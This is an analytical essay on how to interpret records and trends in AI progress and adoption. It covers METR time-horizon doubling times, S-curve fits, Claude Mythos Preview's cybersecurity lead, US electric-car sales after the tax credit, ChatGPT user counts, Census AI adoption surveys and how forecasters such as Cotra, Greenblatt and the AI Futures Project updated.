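Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. METR's move to a new task suite in January 2026 cut the estimated doubling time for the same period from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals. Small shifts in individual estimates can still change the slope of the trend if the earlier models move one way and the later ones another.

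The small number of models also limits what can be concluded. METR's original report noted that doubling times might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate was based on only six data points. Later models confirmed it, but a reader at the time would have been right to treat it as a hint.

The scale itself may be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model series with steadily rising ability would move quickly through that range and then appear to slow down. Leading models are now well beyond 30 minutes, so this unevenness can't explain their recent pace. But it could have made their earlier progress look faster than it was, which would hide part of a later acceleration.

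Errors that affect every model alike matter much less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a different statistical model to METR's results and obtained an 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. METR staff and others disputed parts of the calculation, which depends on how to treat tasks that are unusually hard for their length. But under the new model the 50% horizon still doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor, or making a systematic error in the human times, moves the line on a logarithmic graph up or down but doesn't change its slope. A forecaster can therefore trust the doubling time more than any single horizon.

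None of these checks shows how general the speed-up is. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. TasteVal was meant to measure judgement, but its tasks also have quick, measurable results. METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks.

Progress on work that is harder to check has been slower, or at least has reached a lower level. According to Newsroom America, METR's November tests found that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models' judgement could be improving just as quickly from a lower starting point, and nobody can test that without several years of comparable results.

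### Could it be the steep part of an S-curve?

Growth that looks exponential may be about to level off. Many technologies follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises exponentially at first, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Before the inflection point, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR had dismissed this possibility too quickly. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

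They also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown. In their model, a system's ability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own S-curve. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was expected to do so in June 2026. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, then levels off. A long exponential record would then come from a series of breakthroughs and continue only as long as new ones arrived.

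The idea is plausible, and the history of AI fits it reasonably well, but the statistical evidence from Ge and colleagues is less persuasive. They judged each curve by its squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm. A 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the sum of squares, while missing a one-minute horizon completely adds 1, so a handful of recent models determined which curve fit better. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential, and they tested both curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They acknowledged that the errors of the two curves were not directly comparable and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

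Later results rule out the simple version, in which the sigmoid's inflection point was in June 2025. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and the longest horizon METR had measured by then was under two hours, so the curve would never rise much above four hours. Cotra's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, is higher than that, and so is the lower end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

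The two-part version is harder to reject. It predicts a slowdown after June 2026. METR still found exponential growth in November, but growth changes little in the first months after an inflection, and a new suite of tasks makes a small change harder to see. If progress continues because AI now helps with the research, Ge and colleagues could fairly call this the next breakthrough their theory requires.

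*METR Time Horizons* reached a similar forecast from different reasoning. It attributed the faster pace to a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning. That spending can't keep growing faster than total spending once it makes up a large share of the total, so the paper expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. METR's finding that training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against a return to the old pace soon, though the forecast period has another year left.

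Data on past models alone will not show whether progress has sped up. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four shapes using results up to GPT-5.2: steady exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in September 2028 with steady exponential growth, and in November 2027 with a quadratic, one of the accelerating curves. The curve that levelled off almost never reached one month.

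### Claude Mythos Preview, a model ahead of its time

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this claim by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

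Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several benchmarks were nearly saturated, which hid the gap. Newer and harder tests of exploit-writing separated the models and contributed much of the estimated lead. The estimate is therefore sensitive to which benchmarks existed in the spring of 2026, as its wide interval suggests.

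Seven months is a small jump by historical standards. AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years. The jump looks large in AI because seven months of ordinary progress now considerably changes what a model can do.

A series made only of record-setters leaves out weaker models, so an outlier shows up as a long gap before the next record, not as a fall. If Mythos Preview had been an outlier and the trend had stayed where it was, there should have been no new record for about seven months. Claude Mythos 5 beat it after two. On CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model must carry out a whole attack, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. The improvement was modest, and both models came from the same family, so a record from a rival's model would have been stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was not an outlier.

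GPT-5.5 provides some of that confirmation. It came from a different company, and its entire interval lies above the old trend. As with the three airliners over the Atlantic, two separate designs running ahead of schedule at the same time suggest a shared cause, which here is probably that the trend had begun to steepen. In that case, about three months of the lead would be due to the industry as a whole and the other four to Anthropic, though the intervals are so wide that this split is only a rough guide.

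Reports of newly discovered software flaws seemed to provide more dramatic evidence. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the number found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are:

**flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar**

May's figure was 3.6 times the average, so a 3.6-fold increase in spending could have produced it even if the tools hadn't improved. Spending did rise sharply. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme. Nobody published figures for spending before and after, so outsiders can't separate the effect of higher spending from that of better tools.

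Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl was an unusually hard test because it had been checked so many times, but the test comes close to holding past effort to find flaws fixed, which the industry-wide count does not. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

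The same question applies to Anthropic's overall progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the company's public models could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out because they have kept improving at the faster rate. Adding the latest unreleased model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

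These extra readings need to be dated the same way as the public ones. If an analyst dated public models by their release and internal models by their first test, a typical two-month delay between test and release would make 12 months of progress appear to take ten, a false acceleration of 20%. The estimate for all developers is lower, so Mythos may have broken Anthropic's trend more than the industry's. If rival models kept pace with Anthropic's through 2027, that would show that the faster slope was general. If they fell steadily behind, it would look more like one company's lead.

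## What does a record number of users or sales show?

Benchmarks measure what AI models can do, while user counts, sales and revenue measure how widely people have adopted them. A record number of users or sales can come from lasting adoption, but it can also come from a busy season, a promotion or a deadline that makes people buy earlier. Companies sometimes change their definition of a user or report their best day as if it were typical, and many people sign up for a product and never come back. A company can also choose which of its many measures to announce, and one of them is usually at a record high.

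### Electric cars and the end of a tax credit

Until the end of September 2025, Americans who bought a new electric car could claim a federal tax credit of up to $7,500. In the last quarter before the credit expired, they bought an estimated 438,487 electric cars, almost 20% more than in the previous record quarter, according to Kelley Blue Book, a subsidiary of Cox Automotive. The company warned that the rush to claim the credit had inflated sales, and that they would probably be much lower in the next quarter.

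In the year before the rush, from July 2024 to June 2025, sales averaged about 328,000 a quarter. The table compares later quarters with that average. Its figures come from Cox Automotive's quarterly reports, including *Electric Vehicle Sales Report Q2 2026* (2026) and *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026), and from EVXL's *The 2025 EV Sales Numbers Are In* (2026).

| Quarter | Electric cars sold | Share of new cars | Difference from 328,000 |
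|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 (record) | 438,487 | 10.5% | +110,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 234,171 | 5.8% | −94,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 215,666 | 5.8% | −112,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 247,226 | 5.8% | −81,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 262,649 | 6.4% | −65,000 |

The simplest correction is to average the record quarter with the one after it, which gives 336,000. This cancels out any shift of purchases between the two quarters, and it shows that sales over the half-year were about 4.5% lower than in the same half of 2024, despite the record. But the average would have been a poor forecast, because buyers no longer had the credit a year after the record, and sales were 22% below the average as a result.

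Purchases brought forward can explain only part of the slump. Sales in the record quarter were about 110,000 above the earlier average, while sales over the next four quarters fell short of that average by a combined 352,000. Even if all the extra buyers would otherwise have bought a car during those four quarters, they would account for less than a third of the shortfall. Adding the 110,000 back to the four quarters gives an underlying rate of about 268,000 a quarter, 18% below the rate before the rush, so the record hid a downward level shift.

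UC Davis' *The EV Cliff Arrived on Schedule, But Not Just Buyers Ran Away* looks at the causes in California. A survey by the university's researchers suggested that losing the credit would reduce sales by about 20% (15% in the article's summary). Electric cars' share of new registrations in the state fell by 35%, from 21% in 2025 to 13.7% in early 2026, and the article attributes the rest of the drop to carmakers cancelling or delaying models. This probably overstates the carmakers' part, because the 2025 average includes the record quarter, and the buyers who had rushed to beat the deadline were still missing from the market in early 2026.

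The recovery since then may also be partly temporary. Petrol prices jumped after the war in Iran began, and the California Energy Commission (2026) reported that zero-emission vehicles' share of the state's new-car sales rose by 3.3 percentage points in the second quarter. Nationally, ordinary hybrids reached a record 16% of sales in the same quarter, according to EIA's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026). Higher petrol prices would help to explain that record too.

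Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes the effect of seasons, but it fails when the earlier quarter was itself distorted. Cox Automotive described sales in the third quarter of 2026 as the best in a year and also as 39.5% lower than a year earlier. Both statements are true, but neither measures the trend well. Compared with the third quarter of 2024, before the rush, sales were down 22%. If sales stay at the third quarter's 262,649 in the last quarter of 2026, they will be 12% higher than a year earlier, and journalists may report a return to growth.

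### Songs that few people play

In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks draw only 1–3% of streams. Making a track with AI takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so uploads can keep setting records even if hardly anyone listens.

Streams are a better measure of demand, though the comparison is a little unfair to AI music. The total covers Deezer's whole catalogue, including decades of hits, and most new songs by people get few plays too. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. However, fraud inflates AI music's share of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% still were, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up only 0.15–0.45% of all streams. A fairer test would compare genuine plays per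 track for AI and human songs uploaded in the same month.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and over 100 million people were paying for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A weekly user is normally an account that used the product at least once in the past seven days, so someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who uses it all day, and a person with two accounts can count twice.

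The number of active users depends heavily on the period counted. If each user had a 50% chance of opening ChatGPT in any given week, independently of other weeks, a count over four weeks would be 1.9 times the weekly count. In July 2026 OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users", as CTV News reported, but it gave no period and referred to its models rather than to ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't belong in the same series as the weekly figures below.

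| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the last figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | – |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | 48 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | about 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 43 million |

The first two figures come from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The October figure comes from The Keyword, the February figure from eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and the September figure from ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

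All of these figures are round numbers, which companies tend to announce when they cross a threshold, so the apparent slowdown in the winter of 2025–26 could be partly due to rounding. Growth may also have continued even though the December figure was still "more than 1.2 billion". At 43 million new users a month, ChatGPT would have had about 1.29 billion by then, which OpenAI could have described in the same words.

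A record can also fall short of expectations. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Someone who had relied on that target should have lowered their forecast the week OpenAI set the record.

Some ChatGPT users are students, so use should dip during school holidays. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 10% in June 2023 and by about as much again in July. School holidays could explain the fall, but so could fading novelty. The weekly user counts don't show which explanation is right. The jump between July and September 2026 coincided with the return to school in much of the world, but in 2025 the number of users grew as fast from April to early August as it did from August to October.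 Figures for individual countries would be a better test, because Australian and Brazilian schools have their long break around January. If use in each country fell during that country's holidays, fading novelty would not explain the pattern.

### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% at first said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Changing the question raised the figure more than the previous two years of growth had. On a graph that joins the two series, the jump would look exactly like a level shift, and a structural break test would detect it with high confidence.

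Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that, under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. That is about 0.7 percentage points a month, almost three times the earlier pace. But new technologies often spread along an S-curve, and on the simplest kind the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow at a constant rate. Those odds grew by about 4% a month under both questions, so by this measure adoption hasn't sped up. The next reading will start a third series because the Bureau has since reworded the question again.

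Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau sends each survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, and that each business answers once every 12 weeks. Consecutive surveys therefore question different businesses, and a small change between them may reflect only who answered. Willison averages six surveys at a time, which covers the whole panel once. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. The Bureau changed the question two months later, which left little time to see whether the fall would last. Under the new question, however, use has risen steadily among firms of every size.

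Measures based on payments give much higher figures. Ramp, an American company that issues business payment cards and handles bills, counts a customer as an AI user if it pays for an AI product in a given month. In late 2025, Ramp put the share of AI users at over 40%, while the Census Bureau put it at about 10%.

Much of the gap comes from which businesses each one covers. The Bureau samples employers of every kind, including many small shops and local services, while Ramp covers only its own customers, who are more likely to be technology companies. Larger firms are also more likely to report using AI: 40.7% of those with at least 250 staff told the Bureau in October 2026 that they did, well above the figure for all firms. Weighting firms by their number of employees therefore raises the overall rate. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in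 Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, gives 18% of firms, but 32% when weighted by employment.

Payment records count subscriptions that nobody uses and miss free tools, employees' own accounts and AI built into software that the firm already buys. A survey can include the uses that payment records miss, but only if the person answering knows about them. The Bureau's first question also excluded firms that used AI only for tasks such as marketing or accounts. The Census sample is the better guide for forecasting how many firms will ever use AI, while payment records are more useful for quickly detecting whether similar firms have started to spend more.

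### When total growth speeds up but no company does

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Part of the acceleration is therefore a composition effect, because Anthropic's share of the total rose and pulled the combined growth rate towards its own.

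In the following example, one firm triples its revenue every year and another multiplies it by ten.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Firm B | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 11 | 40 | 190 | 1,270 |
| Growth of the total | – | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

The total accelerates although both firms grow at a constant rate. If firm B starts the year with a share s of total revenue, then

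**growth of the total = (1 − s) × growth of A + s × growth of B**

As s approaches 1, total growth approaches that of firm B and stops accelerating.

The same formula implies that this composition effect explains only about a third of the real acceleration, if OpenAI grew 3.5-fold a year throughout and Anthropic 10-fold. For total revenue to grow 4.7-fold in 2025, Anthropic must have started that year with about 18% of it, and would have ended with 39%. The changing shares would then have raised total growth from 4.0-fold in 2024 to an annualised 5.5-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while Todd's figures rise from 3.2 to 8. If OpenAI instead grew 3-fold a year, the low end of Todd's range, the effect explains about half of the acceleration.

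The rest requires at least one company to have sped up, and Anthropic did. Todd reports that its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. This means that revenue tripled in that quarter, and the annualised rate assumes that it will triple in each of the next three quarters. Todd doubts that Anthropic could sustain this, because it couldn't get enough computing power.

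OpenAI's revenue growth fits Todd's range. OpenAI says its revenue was $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024. Panto, a software company, puts OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month, or $6 billion a quarter, by the time it had 900 million weekly users in early 2026. A sixfold rise in about 15 months is 4.2-fold a year, or 3.6-fold if the first figure was really $1.2 billion. Either way, there is little sign that OpenAI's revenue growth had sped up.

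Whether Todd's total keeps accelerating depends on where Anthropic's customers come from. A company can grow faster than its market by winning customers from rivals, but only while the rivals have customers to lose. The total leaves out Gemini, so a business that switched from Gemini to Claude would add to it even if the use of AI did not increase. Todd therefore proposed watching whether Anthropic's growth rate fell towards OpenAI's once Anthropic had caught up.

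### Better measures of lasting adoption

Retention, the share of new users who are still active some months later, is the most direct evidence of whether adoption will last. Suppose two apps each gain a million sign-ups a month, but one keeps 90% of its users each month and the other keeps 50%. After a year, both have had 12 million sign-ups, but the first has 7.2 million active users, while the second has 2 million and has almost stopped growing. If sign-ups stopped when a promotion ended, the second would lose half its users within a month.

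For a car, the equivalent is whether owners choose the same technology again. UC Davis reports that the vast majority of Californian households that buy an electric car later buy another. That is a reason to expect the market to hold up better than the quarterly figures for early 2026 suggested, if carmakers still offer models those households want.

Repeat use shows how much a technology matters to the people counted as users. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The share of firms using AI can grow by only about 45% before it reaches 100%,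 but the hours could grow many times over. A forecast based only on the number of adopters could therefore miss most of the possible growth.

Spending is harder to inflate than a user count, because people tend to cancel what they don't value. In February 2026 ChatGPT had over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews. Together they made up about 6.6% of weekly users. By December, paying users were about 8.3% of the total. If both figures cover the same groups, the number of paying users grew by about 70% while weekly users grew by a third. Free trials and discounts can still inflate the number of subscribers, so renewals at full price are better evidence than first payments. Revenue figures can also mislead. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* announced $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue, which means a pace of about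 $83 million a month, not $1 billion already earned.

Dividing users by the number of people who could use a product shows how much room is left for growth. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 14% of the world's population, or 17% excluding China, where OpenAI doesn't offer it. The two numbers must count the same thing. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. If every household had two adults who decided independently whether to use AI, 57% of households would have a user even if only 34% of adults used it. The Bureau also published the answers ten months after collecting them in June 2025, and by then ChatGPT alone had gained hundreds of millions of users worldwide.

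## How far should a forecaster move on the day of an AI record?

An AI record should usually change a forecaster's estimate of AI's current level more than their estimate of how fast it is improving, because two readings a few weeks apart contain little information about speed. But any change in the estimated level carries over to every later date, so a long-range forecast can move a lot even when the estimated speed hardly changes.

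### Opus 4.6, worked through

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, after METR had corrected its first figure. Suppose a forecaster was torn between a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019, and one of four months, closer to the pace of recent models. Starting from 5 hours, the two trends predict

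5 × 2^(2.5/7) = 6.4 hours

5 × 2^(2.5/4) = 7.7 hours

The reading was far above both. What matters for the slope is how much likelier it was under one trend than under the other, which depends on the size of the measurement error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is (ln 66 − ln 5.3) / 3.92, or 0.64. The slower trend missed by ln(12/6.4), or 0.63, and the faster one by ln(12/7.7), or 0.44. The odds in favour of the faster trend are then

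**exp[(0.63² − 0.44²) / (2 × 0.64²)] ≈ 1.3**

A forecaster who had thought the two trends equally likely should now give the faster one a 56% chance. The evidence is weak because the trends have had little time to diverge. Their predictions differ by only 20% after 2.5 months and take more than nine months to differ by a factor of two.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 5 hours. In a METR (2026) post on the limits of time horizons, one of the main researchers behind the measure admitted having no idea whether it was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Errors that the two models share should partly cancel, but according to the post, the error bars for such comparisons are only a bit smaller. Another assumption is that the error is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but even on that scale the published interval extends much further above 12 hours than below.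 Both trends predict values below 12 hours, so the lower half of the interval may be the better guide to the error.

| Change to the calculation | Odds for a 4-month over a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| Opus 4.5 really stood at 3.5 hours | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.5 really stood at 6.5 hours | 1.1 |
| Error taken from the lower half of the interval | 1.8 |
| Reading of 14.5 hours, as first published | 1.4 |
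| Reading of 7 h 38 min, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 1.0 |

The last row uses a figure from METR's re-analysis, and a strict comparison would use a figure for Opus 4.5 adjusted in the same way. Even the highest odds, 1.8, would raise a 50% belief only to 64%. The calculation assumes that every new model falls exactly on its trend line, but real models scatter around it, which weakens the evidence further.

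### Why the year-end forecast can still jump

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

Growing from 5 hours to 24 in 13 months means doubling every 5.7 months. On that path, the horizon would have been 6.8 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours, the whole path was too low by a factor of 1.8. Correcting for that raises the year-end forecast from 24 hours to 43, above the January forecast's 80th percentile, even if the doubling time stays the same.

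A careful forecaster would count only part of the surprise in the 12-hour reading. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the level before the reading had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The shrinkage formula then keeps 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.64²), or 38%, of the surprise. That puts the current level at 8.4 hours and the year-end forecast at 30 hours, a rise of about a quarter. The change in the slope matters much less. With 10.5 months left in the year, moving from 50% to 56% confidence in the faster trend raises the weighted (geometric) average of the two by only about 5%.

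Cotra abandoned the 24-hour median within two months, guessing in a second Planned Obsolescence (2026) post that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours from 12 would require the horizon to double every 3.4 months. The new reading can justify raising the forecast from 24 hours to as much as 43, but most of the remaining increase must come from a belief in faster growth, and the reading was again only about 1.3-to-1 evidence for that belief.

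Cotra had other evidence. The suite contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also suspected that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a model that could handle two weeks of work might soon handle much more.

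Later results support the direction of this change. In November, METR's staff put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 90 hours by the end of December. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, would grow to 40. The January median was therefore probably much too low, but the February reading alone was not enough to show it.

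### A record that lengthened a forecast

A record can also lead a forecaster to expect slower progress, if it falls short of what they had expected. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it had the longest time horizon yet measured, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

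Greenblatt had noticed that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. This could have been a slope change, but the data also fitted a level shift, with a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3 and then growth near the old rate. There were only a few months of data after the possible break. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

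The faster pace continued. At a 170-day doubling time starting from GPT-5, the horizon would have been 4.8 hours when Opus 4.6 was released, which is below that model's confidence interval. By spring 2026, Greenblatt had raised the 15% to just under 30%, higher than where it had started (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026).

When Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's competing model both exceeded expectations, Greenblatt did not update much on that alone, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations again. Greenblatt had also seen AI agents do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

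Waiting for a second surprise was reasonable, but Greenblatt had not done so before the August update. A commenter asked at the time whether he was overreacting to the release of a single model. The low level was a good reason to expect automation somewhat later, but there was little evidence that growth had returned to its old pace.

### Three updates from one group

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, publishes its forecasts several times a year. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after Opus 4.6, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They were forecasting when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

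Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this milestone would require, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by more than six months (4 × log₂ 3). One model can be evidence about both the growth rate and the difficulty of the goal, but a forecaster who adjusts both should check that they haven't counted the same surprise twice.

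The group's timelines hardly changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon full automation of coding would require. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which led the group to make a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

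The group read METR's report as showing that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. You get the same figure if progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. The same calculation converts METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.6.

Even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at less than 4%. When a result is that unexpected, either the model or the result may be wrong. Suppose that METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. A prior of 4% then rises to only 20%. A forecaster who goes higher than that must also doubt the model that produced the 4%. Lifland and colleagues did doubt their model, although they weren't sure what was wrong with it. They also made the simpler argument that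 extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, already led to 2027.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judged full automation to be closer because AI was already better at research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster. Davidson considered separately whether progress would keep accelerating after that. This depended on whether extra AI labour would run short of computing power for experiments, on which Davidson made only a small update. Overall, Davidson thought an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before, but was less confident of one than the AI Futures Project was.

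### Have forecasters moved too little?

These examples come from a few people who publish their reasoning. Forecasting tournaments provide larger samples and score the predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of their predictions with what happened. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the AI results that occurred.

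| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they are not four separate failures.

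Earlier contests had a similar outcome. Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

The same people can also expect too much. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that forecasters had underestimated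 benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications.

People who follow AI closely have recently made errors in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Cotra, who took part, overestimated nearly every benchmark but expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach only $17 billion, while the organisers put it at $30.5 billion. The respondents were not typical forecasters. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people who expected powerful AI fairly soon, and the organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter.

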